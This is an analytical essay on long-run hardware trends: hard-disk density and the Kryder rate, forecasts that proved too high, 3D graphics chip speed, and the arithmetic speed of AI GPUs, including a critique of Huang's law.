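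Rosenthal was interested in this because of archives. People used to assume that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever, since the later years would cost almost nothing. A simple sum shows how much that depends on the Kryder rate. Suppose storage costs C this year and the cost falls by a fraction d every year. Ignoring interest, the total cost of storing the data forever is

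C + C(1 − d) + C(1 − d)² + … = C/d

At a Kryder rate of 40%, storing data forever costs as much as storing it for two and a half years at today's price. At 20% the equivalent is five years, and at 10% it is ten. An archive that budgeted for the old rate would have run short of money even though prices were still falling.

Density then stalled almost completely. Rosenthal wrote in 2020 that for about four years the industry had cut the cost of a byte without making bits smaller.

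### Floods, mergers and flash

In 2011, floods in Thailand shut down factories that made drives and their parts. The number of drives shipped fell from 652 million in 2010 to 577 million in 2012, and the average price of a drive rose by 28%. Average capacity rose by 30%, so the price per gigabyte barely changed. Rosenthal also attributes this flat stretch to the floods. Sellers clearly benefited, and Seagate made a profit of $2.9 billion on revenue of $14.9 billion in 2012, according to *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026).

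The floods cannot explain the slowdown in density. They may have delayed some new models, but density grew by only 10% a year from 2012 to 2016, long after the factories had reopened.

Mergers are a more plausible explanation. By 2012 they had left only three large makers of hard disks: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Companies with fewer rivals can charge more and have less reason to improve their products quickly. Higher prices do not seem to have been the main effect, though, because the price of a gigabyte fell faster than density growth alone would predict. At a constant cost per unit of disk area, density growth of 14% a year would have cut the price by 12% a year, but Fontana and colleagues recorded a fall of 21% a year up to 2016.

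Flash took away much of the market for small drives, especially in laptops. Disk makers sold 425 million drives in 2016, a third fewer than in 2010, and had less revenue to pay for research. Flash did not replace disks for bulk storage, since flash makers shipped about a sixth as many gigabytes as disk makers in 2016 and charged eight times as much per gigabyte. The loss of revenue may have delayed heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), though these figures are not enough to estimate by how much.

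Tape provides a useful comparison here. It is also a magnetic medium, and its makers mostly reuse technology from disks. It had only one remaining drive manufacturer, and sales of the most common type of cartridge fell from 27 million in 2008 to 19 million in 2016. If a shrinking market and little competition were enough to stop progress, tape density should have stalled too. Instead it kept growing by more than 20% a year. The obvious difference is that a bit on one of these cartridges covers more than 200 times the area of a bit on a disk, so tape was nowhere near the thermal limit. (Tape makers could also borrow advances that disk makers had already paid for, so this is not a perfect test.)

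### Forecasts that assumed the old rate

In the 2005 Scientific American profile, Mark Kryder expected 400 or 500 billion bits per square inch within four years, and a trillion in "another six years or so". The four-year forecast was right, since IBM's series gives 530 billion for 2009. He expected the trillion in about 2011, but drives did not reach it until 2014 or 2015, depending on the source. His forecast implied growth of 44% a year from 2005, but actual growth was about 25%.

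Hitachi's June 2009 forecast went wrong in a similar way. According to The Register, a Hitachi executive expected densities of about 600 billion bits per square inch within a year, 1,200 billion in 2011 or 2012, and 2,400 billion by 2013 or 2014. Density reached 635 billion in 2010, but only 750 billion in 2012 and 900 billion in 2014.

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, made the most ambitious forecast. They assumed that density would keep growing by 40% a year until 2020 and calculated how much a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would then hold. The paper's abstract gives about 40 terabytes for about $40, while the news article *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) gives more than 14 terabytes for the same price. Eleven years of 40% growth would multiply capacity by 40, turning a 500-gigabyte drive into a 20-terabyte one, so the lower figure is closer to what the 40% assumption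 implies.

Both capacity forecasts were far too high. The best 2.5-inch drives held 667 gigabytes per platter in 2014, and by 2020 a two-disk model held about 2 terabytes. Disk storage of any kind cost about $27 a terabyte in 2020, against a forecast of $2.90 using the lower capacity and $1 using the higher one. The 2009 article gives a price of about $100 for a 500-gigabyte drive, or $200 a terabyte. To reach $2.90, prices had to fall by 32% a year, but they fell by 17%, which left the 2020 price about nine times the forecast.

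Kryder and Kim mainly asked whether another technology would be cheaper than disks in 2020, and they correctly expected that none would. Even on optimistic assumptions, flash cost about $85 a terabyte that year. They were less accurate about the reason, expecting flash to reach a technical limit before 2020. Manufacturers got around that limit by stacking memory cells in layers, and by late 2020 Micron was shipping 176-layer chips.

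Two later forecasts allowed for slower growth and were still too high. CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016* reports a projection by the market research firm IHS iSuppli that density would grow by 19% a year. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes a roadmap published that year by an industry group, the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, which projected density growth of 30% a year and 100-terabyte drives by 2025.

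| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kryder, 2005, for 2011 | 1,000 billion bits per square inch | 750 billion | 1.3 |
| Hitachi, 2009, for 2014 | 2,400 billion bits per square inch | 900 billion | 2.7 |
| Kryder and Kim, 2009, for 2020 | 14 to 40 terabytes on two 2.5-inch disks | About 2 terabytes | 7 to 20 |
| IHS iSuppli, 2012, for 2016 | 1,800 billion bits per square inch | 1,100 billion | 1.6 |
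| Industry roadmap, 2014, for 2025 | 100-terabyte drives | 44 terabytes in early 2026 | At least 2.3 |

Hitachi and the industry consortium were both counting on new recording methods that had not yet reached the market, and those methods arrived late. Forecasts of physical limits, by contrast, had tended to be too pessimistic. Evans and colleagues mention a 1997 study that put the maximum density at 36 billion bits per square inch. By 2011 drives had reached more than ten times that, thanks partly to better error correction and more precise head positioning. Drives in 2016 held nearly twice as much per square inch as in 2010, so it would have been a mistake in 2010 to predict that disks were about to stop improving. But the nearness of the limit was a good reason to expect slower growth, and few of these forecasters gave it enough weight.

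### Disks in 2026

HAMR drives are now in large-scale use. In March 2026 Seagate announced that it was making drives of up to 44 terabytes for two large cloud companies. The drives have ten platters, and the 44-terabyte model fits 4.4 terabytes on each, partly by using shingling. Seagate expects HAMR to make up half of its shipments of high-capacity data-centre drives by the end of 2026, according to *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026), a Russian report on the company's October results.

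Growth has remained slow since 2014. Scaling IBM's 2017 figure of 1.4 terabytes per platter down to the lower density of 2014 gives about 1.15 terabytes. Reaching 4.4 terabytes per platter in 2026 requires growth of 12% a year, or a doubling every 6.2 years. The largest drives of 2014 held 8 to 10 terabytes, so capacity per drive grew by 13% to 15% a year and doubled about every five years. This was faster than growth per platter because drives also gained platters.

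Seagate's plans do not suggest a large recent acceleration, which an average over twelve years could hide. The company intends to send customers drives with more than 5 terabytes per platter for testing in late 2027, and TechSpot reports that these will hold more than 50 terabytes. Going from 4 to 5 terabytes per platter in 21 months is growth of 14% a year. At the 39% a year of 2003 to 2011, platters would reach 7.1 terabytes in that time. Seagate has fitted 8 terabytes on a platter, but only in the laboratory. Products used to follow laboratory demonstrations by about two years, according to Plumer and colleagues, but HAMR has been slower. Researchers had demonstrated 1.4 trillion bits per square inch by 2015, and if Rosenthal was right about the four years without smaller bits, drives on sale in 2020 still had not matched it.

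Seagate's management is more optimistic about total capacity. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports from the company's October earnings call that management expects to ship about 25% more data-centre storage each year, mainly through higher density. That is possible for a while even if the best drives improve by 14% a year, because the average drive Seagate sells is well behind the best one and can catch up.

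HAMR has not restored the old rate. So far it has had a similar effect to perpendicular recording after 2005, which kept density growth from slowing further. Its lead over older methods is still small. Western Digital expected to reach 40 terabytes with older methods in 2026 before releasing a 44-terabyte HAMR drive, according to Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler*. But HAMR has much more room to improve, and Seagate's roadmap goes up to 10 terabytes per platter.

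Meanwhile the price of a terabyte has gone up. Dividing Seagate's revenue by the capacity it shipped gives about $15.00 a terabyte in the quarter to mid-2025, $16.50 a year later and $19.20 in the quarter to early October 2026. Prices had been falling until then. Compared with IBM's industry average of $39 in 2016, $15 means a decline of about 10% a year, half the rate of 2012 to 2016. (One company's revenue is not quite comparable with an industry average, so this is a rough figure.)

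Customers without long-term contracts pay much more. In one vendor's index, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, the price of a 30-terabyte drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, or from $16.50 to $40.50 a terabyte. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the retail price of an 8-terabyte drive rose from about $200 to $400 in a year. In Germany, retail disk prices rose 134% in the year to September, according to Günsch's *Speicherpreise im Check*, while the official consumer price figure for October was up only 41%, according to mobiFlip's *Technikpreise 2026* (2026). Flash prices rose even faster, to 18.6 times the price of disk per terabyte in the index Tom's Hardware reported.

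The cause this time is demand from AI data centres. Seagate has allocated most of its data-centre output into 2028, with some contracts running to 2030, and has decided to increase capacity per drive instead of making more drives. Its cost per terabyte is still falling, but an analyst on the October call put the decline at around 5% a year, down from 15%. The company blamed more expensive parts. With costs falling and prices rising, its gross margin rose from 37% in mid-2025 to more than 57% in the quarter to October 2026.

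## The speed of 3D graphics chips

From the late 1990s to about 2008, 3D graphics chips doubled in speed every 10 to 18 months on most measures, while transistor counts doubled about every two years. Since then, graphics speed has doubled only about every two and a half years. Drawing an image splits into millions of small calculations that barely depend on each other, so engineers could turn extra transistors into speed by repeating the same circuit many times. Unlike the growth in hard disks, the early growth in graphics speed did not depend on a series of new physical effects.

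### How a chip draws a 3D image

A game describes each object as a mesh of triangles. Each corner of a triangle, or vertex, has a position in space and usually a colour and a surface direction. Owens, Luebke and colleagues (2005), in *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware*, divide the work of turning this list into a picture into four stages:

1. **Geometry.** The chip calculates where each vertex appears on the screen. It multiplies the position, written as four numbers, by a 4×4 grid of numbers that describes the camera. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. The chip then divides by the fourth number of the result, which makes distant objects smaller.
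2. **Rasterisation.** The chip works out which pixels each triangle covers. The part of a triangle that falls on one pixel is a fragment.
3. **Shading.** The chip calculates a colour for each fragment from the lighting and from textures. A texture is an image that the chip wraps around an object, such as a photograph of bricks on a flat wall.
4. **Composition.** Several fragments often fall on the same pixel. The chip usually keeps the one closest to the camera and writes its colour into the memory that holds the finished image.

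The position of one vertex does not depend on any other vertex, and the colour of one fragment rarely depends on other fragments. *The GeForce 6800* (Montrym and Moreton, 2005) describes a chip from 2004 that uses this independence. It has six processors that run one small program on every vertex, and sixteen that run another on every fragment. Shadows are harder to handle this way, because the chip has to check whether any other triangle blocks the light.

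Having so many independent fragments also lets a graphics chip keep working while it waits for memory. When one fragment needs part of a texture from memory, its processor works on some of the hundreds of others it has in progress. An ordinary processor (CPU) mostly runs programs in which each step needs the result of the last one. Its designers therefore use many of the transistors to guess which instruction comes next and to keep recent data close by, which leaves fewer for arithmetic.

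### Triangles, pixels and frames per second

Triangles per second, or vertices per second, measures the speed of the geometry stage. Pixels per second, or the fill rate, measures how fast the chip can write colours to the image. The theoretical fill rate is the clock speed multiplied by the number of pixels per clock cycle. Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999 had four pipelines running at 120 MHz, which gives the 480 million pixels per second that the IEEE Computer Society lists for it. Frames per second is the number of complete images the card produces each second, and is the speed a player notices.

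Nvidia's RIVA 128 of 1997 could draw 100 million pixels per second. A 1,024 by 768 screen has about 790,000 pixels. If objects overlapped so that the card drew each pixel three times on average, a frame required drawing 2.4 million pixels, and the card could draw 42 frames per second, or 108 on a 640 by 480 screen.

A chip's fill rate sets only an upper limit on the frame rate, because the slowest part of the system determines the actual rate. A 1998 Graphics Hardware presentation, *Where are the bottlenecks in graphics?*, gives the memory traffic for a million triangles and 100 million pixels per second. Writing the pixels takes 1.2 gigabytes per second and reading the textures takes 0.4, which together equals the memory bandwidth of the RIVA 128. But the computer also had to move 0.3 to 0.5 gigabytes of triangle data per second through its main memory, and this was the actual bottleneck,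 so doubling the chip's fill rate would not have increased the frame rate.

Triangle rates are the least reliable of these figures. Montrym and Moreton's article gives the GeForce 6800 a rate of 400 million vertices per second, but their conference slides on the same chip give 600 million. Six processors at 400 MHz reach the higher figure if each vertex takes four cycles, which is enough time to calculate its position but not its lighting.

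### The claim of a doubling every six months

In 2002 David Kirk, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a talk titled *How Long can Graphics Chips Exceed Moore's Law?* According to the abstract, single-chip PC graphics had come to rival professional workstations a few years earlier, and performance had since grown "at a rate approaching doubling every 6 months". The abstract calls this growth "not only possible, but inevitable", but does not specify how performance was measured. Kirk had explained in GameSpot's *Interview With Nvidia's David Kirk* that a graphics chip can double in power every six months instead of every 18 because it can use its transistors better than a CPU can.

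Doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year and about a thousandfold in five years. Earlier graphics hardware also improved quickly, but at a lower rate. Hanrahan (2001), in *Why is Graphics Hardware So Fast?*, estimates that the speed of workstations from Silicon Graphics (SGI), the leading maker, grew about 75% a year, doubling every 15 months. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025), triangles per second grew by a factor of nearly 2.5 a year before 1999, doubling every nine months.

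John Hart, a computer graphics researcher at the University of Illinois, gave a much lower figure in 2003. According to *Graphics Faster Than Moore*, published by the benchmarking organisation SPEC, Hart showed that graphics processing was exceeding Moore's law by more than 40%. SPEC does not name a measure either, and the 40% is ambiguous. It could mean that graphics performance had 1.4 times the annual percentage growth of Moore's law, or 1.4 times its annual growth factor. Moore's law itself could mean a doubling every 18 or 24 months. The four combinations give doubling times between 10 and 18 months, and annual growth between 58% and 122%, compared with the 300% implied by Kirk's figure.

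The measurements published in the following years fit Hart's figure. Owens and colleagues found that pixels per second had grown 1.7-fold a year and vertices per second 2.3-fold, compared with 1.4-fold for CPU performance. Pixel rates therefore doubled every 16 months and vertex rates every 10. They restate their graphics result as "roughly doubling every six months", but neither rate is that fast. *The Evolution of Computer Graphics* (Tamasi, 2008) gives Nvidia's own figures for 1998 to 2007, which are similar. Arithmetic speed grew 2.3-fold a year, texture speed 1.9-fold and memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, which gives doubling times of 10, 13 and 18 months.

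The specifications of Nvidia's leading cards show how uneven this growth was:

| Card | Launch | Pixels (billion per second) | Texture samples (billion per second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RIVA 128 | April 1997 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| TNT2 Ultra | March 1999 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| GeForce2 Ultra | August 2000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| GeForce4 Ti 4600 | February 2002 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
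| GeForce FX 5800 Ultra | March 2003 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | April 2004 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 35 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | June 2008 | 19.2 | 48 | 141 |
| *Doubling time, 1997–2004* | | *1.2 years* | *1.2 years* | *1.6 years* |
| *Doubling time, 2004–2008* | | *2.6 years* | *1.4 years* | *2.1 years* |

Graphics chips did improve at Kirk's rate, but only briefly and on one measure. Between March 1999 and August 2000, the texture sampling rate doubled every 6.2 months and the fill rate every ten months. Over the next 18 months, just before the 2002 talk, both rose by only 20%.

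In Kirk's defence, Nvidia was using transistors for other things in those 18 months. The GeForce3 of 2001 let game developers write their own shading programs. It also skipped triangles hidden behind other objects and compressed its memory traffic, so it could draw more frames than its listed rates suggest. But doubling every six months from the RIVA 128 to the GeForce4 would have multiplied performance by about 800, and the listed rates rose by factors of only 12 and 24. These techniques are unlikely to have made up the difference.

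Growth in the fill rate slowed after 2004, probably because designers used more of their transistors to calculate each pixel's colour. Tamasi lists 12 billion arithmetic operations per second for the FX 5800 in 2003 and 1,080 billion for the GTX 200 series in 2008, a doubling every nine months.

### Where the gains came from

The RIVA 128 drew one pixel per clock cycle at 100 MHz, and the GeForce 6800 Ultra drew sixteen at 400 MHz. Fill rate therefore rose 64-fold, with a factor of 4 (two doublings) from clock speed and a factor of 16 (four doublings) from parallel pipelines.

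The extra pipelines needed more transistors, and the number on each chip rose from about 4 million to 222 million, a factor of 55. The chip's area grew from 71 to 303 square millimetres, a factor of 4.3, and the number of transistors per square millimetre rose by a factor of 13. On a logarithmic scale, larger chips account for a little over a third of the increase.

Cards also used more power and cost more. The best GeForce3 was rated at 29 watts in 2001, and HW Museum's *The Ultimate GPU Benchmark* gives about 70 watts for a card with the GeForce 6800's chip. The RIVA 128 cost $199 at launch, while Owens and colleagues put a typical new card in 2005 at $400 to $500. At those prices, the 64-fold rise in fill rate is a 26- to 32-fold rise in fill rate per dollar, which doubled every 1.4 to 1.5 years instead of every 1.2.

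Owens, in *Streaming Architectures and Technology Trends*, estimates that each year manufacturers could fit 50% more transistors on a chip and make each transistor 15% faster. Together, these raise what a chip can do by 71% a year. Pixels per second grew at almost exactly this rate, so on this measure graphics chips did not improve faster than the underlying technology. Graphics designers turned nearly all of the technology's gains into performance, while CPU designers, with the same transistors, managed about 40% a year.

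Vertex processing grew faster because Nvidia's chips started with no hardware for it. The graphics hardware in SGI's workstations filled several circuit boards, but Nvidia's first successful cards had a single chip and left the geometry to the computer's CPU, which could not keep up. *The Widening Gap*, a 1999 Graphics Hardware presentation, warned that the rest of the graphics chip was improving faster than Moore's law and that even several CPUs could not feed it. Nvidia put a geometry unit on the GeForce 256 later that year. *Programmable Graphics Pipelines* (Lindholm, 2026), a talk by the engineer who designed the unit, says that it took up about 6% of the chip and outperformed the geometry board of SGI's 1996 InfiniteReality at a thousandth of the cost. By 2005 Nvidia's best chip had eight vertex units.

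A thousandfold fall in cost in under four years is ten doublings, or about one every five months. Kirk's six months may have come from this fall, though that is a guess based on the abstract also starting from the comparison with workstations. In any case, moving geometry onto the chip is a one-time gain.

Merging the vertex and pixel processors was another one-time gain. A chip with separate processors leaves some of them idle, because large triangles mainly use the pixel units and small ones mainly use the vertex units. In late 2006 Nvidia replaced both with general-purpose units that can do either job. In Tamasi's illustration, the old design scores 4 on a scene with heavy geometry and 8 on one with heavy pixel work, and the new design scores 11 on both.

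The other sources of growth lasted longer, but most of them had limits too:

- **Clock speed.** Faster clocks ran into the heat problem that ended Dennard scaling. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, found that GPU clocks still tripled, from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, with the biggest jump around 2016.
- **Power.** Sun and colleagues show the best cards going from about 150 watts to 300 by 2010–2012 and then levelling off, because air and water cooling could not remove much more heat. This limit turned out to be soft, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has a rating of 575 watts. But twice as much power in over a decade is a small contribution.
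- **Chip size.** From 1997 to 2004 the area doubled every 3.3 years. At that rate, a 2025 chip would be about 15 centimetres on each side. The largest ones are about 750 square millimetres, or less than 3 centimetres on each side. Defects also make large chips expensive.
- **Price.** This can rise for as long as buyers will pay, but it adds nothing to performance per dollar.

Clock speed seems unlikely to be the most important cause of GPU progress, though Sun and colleagues say it is. According to Tamasi, the GTX 200 series of 2008 had 240 small processors, already running at 1.5 GHz. Nvidia's Titan X of 2016 had 3,584, according to TechSpot. Nearly all of the later growth in arithmetic speed came from adding processors, which depends on denser transistors.

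Nvidia's forecasts from this period did not allow enough for these limits. Tamasi extrapolated from the 2003 card to 2008, but only the forecast for memory bandwidth was within 10% of the actual figure. Texture speed was a third lower than predicted, and arithmetic speed was over 40% higher. For 2013, Tamasi projected at least 20 trillion operations per second, a cautious figure that required growth of only 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. Yet the fastest GPU in Sun and colleagues' data, from 2019, reached only 16 trillion.

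### Shader counts since 2007

Shaders are the small programs that run on each vertex and fragment, and the word now also refers to the processors that run them. Jon Peddie, a long-standing analyst of the graphics industry, uses the number of these processors to argue that GPUs are still outpacing Moore's law. In *The Evolution of Shaders*, Peddie (2025) reports that the best gaming card had 128 shaders in 2007 and 21,760 in 2025, and puts the increase at 994% a year.

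That annual figure comes from dividing the total percentage increase by 17 years, which ignores compounding. If the number of shaders had grown by 994% a year, it would have passed a billion within seven years. It rose from 128 to 21,760 in 18 years, a factor of 170, which is 33% a year or a doubling every 2.4 years. The cheapest cards went from 16 shaders to 3,840, a doubling every 2.3 years. Both rates are slower than the two-year version of Moore's law. A later version of the article, in *Electronic Design*, leaves out the annual percentages, but Peddie still concludes that the growth "far exceeds Moore's Law".

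Peddie's transistor counts lead to the same conclusion. They rise from 57 million on the GeForce3 in 2001 to 92 billion on a recent chip, a doubling about every 2.2 years. Shader counts have therefore grown at roughly the pace of transistor counts, which is what one would expect if designers fill each new chip with copies of the same circuit. (Huang's law, a more recent claim that GPUs beat Moore's law, is mainly about AI arithmetic.)

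### Speed in games

Adding shaders to a graphics chip speeds up games less than proportionally. In TechSpot's comparison of two Nvidia cards, the GTX 1080 of May 2016 ran games about 60% faster on average than the GTX 980 of September 2014. It had 38% more transistors and a 42% faster clock, which together would nearly double the speed if nothing else limited it, and over 40% more memory bandwidth. The 60% gain corresponds to a doubling every 2.5 years, and the price rose from $529 to between $599 and $699.

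Benchmarks that draw a fixed scene allow comparisons over several generations. Notebookcheck's *The great GPU slowdown*, an opinion piece from January 2025, lists scores in 3DMark Time Spy Extreme, a standard test of this kind:

| Card | Launch | Score | Gain over previous card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 4,000 | |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 7,000 | 75% |
| RTX 3080 Ti | June 2021 | 11,441 | 63% |
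| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 20,692 | 81% |

The score doubled every 2.4 years, about as fast as the number of shaders. Despite the article's title, these figures show no slowdown, and the last gain is the largest. Notebookcheck's argument rests on the next generation, the RTX 50 series, which was not yet on sale and which it estimated would bring a gain of about 25%. If that was right, the slowdown began in 2025. The RTX 5090 was still Nvidia's best gaming card in late 2026, almost two years after its release.

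Fill rate has grown more slowly than benchmark scores. Lecture slides from Linköping University give the RTX 5090 a fill rate of 423 billion pixels per second. The GTX 280's rate was 19.2 billion, which implies a doubling every 3.7 years. The slides call the RTX 5090's rate eight times the 2019 figure, but they list 170 billion for 2019, so the increase is 2.5 times. The slower growth is not necessarily a problem, because screens have a limited number of pixels and newer games do far more work on each one.

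### Upscaling and generated frames

Frames per second used to mean how many times a second a card went through all the drawing stages for every pixel on the screen. Two techniques based on neural networks have changed this.

With upscaling, the card renders a smaller image and a neural network fills in the missing pixels, using earlier frames and information about how objects have moved. Nvidia's version, DLSS, runs on tensor cores, which are circuits built only for multiplying small blocks of numbers. A 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels, but a card that renders at half the width and half the height shades only 2.1 million. The frame rate rises by less than a factor of four, because the number of triangles stays the same and the network takes time to run.

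With frame generation, the card renders two frames in the usual way and a neural network estimates one or more frames between them. Nvidia's RTX 40 cards can insert one frame between each rendered pair, and the RTX 50 cards could insert three at launch. With three inserted frames, a card that renders 60 frames per second can display 240. If it also upscales from a quarter of the pixels, it shades only one in sixteen of the pixels displayed.

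The extra frames make motion look smoother, but they do not make the game respond faster. The effect of a button press can first appear in the next rendered frame, and at 60 rendered frames per second these are 17 milliseconds apart. The delay gets slightly longer, because the card has to finish the later frame before it can show the ones in between. Notebookcheck suggests judging cards by frame latency, the time a card takes to render and display a frame. By that standard, a game that displays 240 frames per second but renders only 60 is no better than one that renders and displays 60.

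Generated frames can also distort a trend. If a new card renders 25% faster than the previous one and displays four frames for every one it renders, up from two, its displayed frame rate is 2.5 times as high. If the cards came out 27 months apart, like the RTX 4090 and 5090, the doubling time is 1.7 years for displayed frames and 7 years for rendered ones. Most of that difference is a one-time gain from changing what counts as a frame. To repeat that gain, the next card would have to display eight frames for every one it renders.

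Ignoring upscaling altogether would be too strict. Graphics has always relied on shortcuts, such as using a texture of a brick wall in place of thousands of triangles. If players cannot tell an upscaled image from a fully rendered one, the time saved is a real improvement. Generated frames are harder to count as performance, because they make motion smoother without making the game respond faster, whereas a higher frame rate used to do both. For a long-run trend in hardware, rendered frames per second at a fixed resolution is the safest measure, since it means the same thing on a card from 2006 as on one from 2025.

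## Arithmetic speed of GPUs used for AI

Published doubling times for the arithmetic speed of GPUs range from 0.8 years to almost three. The shortest is the latest version of Huang's law, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive. The longest comes from a 2022 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The figures differ mainly because analysts count different operations. Since 2016 Nvidia has added circuits that only multiply matrices, switched to shorter number formats and found a way to skip zeros, and analysts can include or leave out each of these changes. For 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, a doubling every 1.4 years since 2007 is probably the best single figure, but part of that growth came from one-time changes.

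### From graphics to general arithmetic

When graphics chips became programmable in the early 2000s, researchers in other fields started using them for their own calculations, which they had to express as drawing tasks. A program stored its numbers as the colours of a texture, told the chip to draw a rectangle, ran a small shading program on every pixel, and read the answers from the finished image.

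Nvidia made this unnecessary in 2006 and 2007. Its new general-purpose units could do many kinds of arithmetic, and its CUDA software let people write ordinary programs for them. In 2008 it added hardware for the 64-bit numbers that scientists often need. Trend estimates generally start around this time, partly because manufacturers had rarely listed arithmetic speeds before. Epoch AI found no such figure for most GPUs from before 2006.

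A GPU's peak arithmetic speed can be calculated from its clock speed and number of cores. In one clock cycle, each core can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, which counts as two operations. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, has 16,896 cores for 32-bit numbers and runs at 1.98 billion cycles per second, so its peak speed on those cores is 16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion, or about 67 trillion operations per second. The same chip can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers because it also has tensor cores.

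### Tensor cores

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers gives 16 results, and each result takes four multiply-and-add steps, for 64 in total. An ordinary core does these steps one at a time. Nvidia's first tensor cores did all 64 in one clock cycle, and later ones handle larger grids.

Much of the gain comes from reducing overhead. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), gives energy figures for an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but reading the instruction and fetching the numbers takes another 30, so about 95% of the energy goes on overhead. With a tensor core, the same 30 picojoules of overhead starts a block of arithmetic that takes 110. If that block is the 64 multiply-and-add steps of the first tensor cores,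 the energy per step falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a factor of 14. Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so using less energy per step allows more steps per second.

Tensor cores first appeared in 2017, in Nvidia's V100. The V100's ordinary cores can do 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its tensor cores 125 trillion. In 2020 Nvidia extended tensor cores to a format that can be used in place of FP32. Ordinary cores have improved little since 2022. Epoch AI lists 67 trillion FP32 operations per second for the H100 and between 62 and 90 trillion for versions of its successor, Blackwell, even though Blackwell contains two large chips instead of one.

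### Shorter number formats

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. Neural networks tolerate this well because each output is the sum of many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel. In the newest 4-bit formats, small blocks of numbers also share a scale factor, so the few available values can cover a different range in each block.

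Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the listed speed. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained hardware for FP16 in 2016, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measures the combined effect of short numbers and tensor cores by comparing speeds on the same chip. Relative to ordinary FP32, tensor cores are on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. A factor of 8 is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the rate at which FP32 speed was growing. A later analysis by Epoch AI credits these features with about half of the overall improvement since their introduction. (It also gives a 59-fold speed-up for the H100 with 8-bit integers. The speeds it lists imply only 30, so the higher figure probably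 assumes that the chip skips half of the multiplications.)

In the newest chips, halving the number of bits can now more than double the speed. The B300, a 2025 version of Blackwell, is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. For Rubin, the generation that went on sale in 2026, Tom's Hardware lists 4,000 trillion operations per second in FP16, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and 35,000 trillion in FP4. Blackwell's B200 does about 2,200 trillion in FP16 and 10,000 trillion in FP4. Nvidia presented the B200 and Rubin 22 months apart, so the doubling time between them is 2.1 years in FP16 and one year in FP4.

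Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their study, reasoning that speeds in these formats are proportional to FP16 speed. That was reasonable for most of the period they covered. But if Nvidia keeps favouring the shortest formats, the choice of format will affect the measured growth rate as well as the measured speed.

### Sparsity and two-die packages

Many weights in a trained neural network are close to zero and contribute little. Nvidia's GPUs have a feature called sparsity that lets them skip zeros. To use it, a developer sets two weights in every group of four to exactly zero, usually with some retraining to recover lost accuracy. The chip then stores only the other two weights and their positions. Dally gives the H100's speed as 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity and 2,000 trillion with it.

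Comparisons often mix figures with and without sparsity. SiliconANGLE (2026) compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with Blackwell's 10,000 trillion, a fivefold difference. But Tom's Hardware lists Rubin's figure as including sparsity. Blackwell's figure with sparsity is 20,000 trillion, so the gain on the same basis is 2.5-fold.

Chip size had also reached a limit, because the machines that print chips can expose only a certain area at once and Nvidia's largest chips already filled most of it. The B200 therefore consists of two chips, each as large as possible. The link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. Nvidia had sold cards with two chips before, such as the K80 of 2014, but with a much slower link. Adding a second chip is like adding a platter to a hard disk: it improves the product, but the manufacturer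 has to make twice as much of the expensive part.

### Huang's law

Jensen Huang originally claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which means doubling every 1.1 years. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with naming the law and reports a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, or a doubling every year. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) gives the exact factor as 1,053, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

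The law has become faster partly because newer chips support shorter numbers. Huang's comparison starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, and ends with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity. Taking out one change at a time gives much slower growth:

| Comparison | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P100 in FP16 to B200 in FP4 with sparsity | 1,053× | 0.8 |
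| Same, with both chips in FP16 | 263× | 1.0 |
| Same, without sparsity | 132× | 1.1 |
| Same, counting one of the B200's two dies | 66× | 1.3 |
| Same, starting from the V100's tensor cores in 2017 | 10× | 2.0 |

The last row leaves out the introduction of tensor cores, which made the V100 more than six times as fast as the P100 from a year earlier. Without that jump, speed doubled every two years, the same rate as Moore's law.

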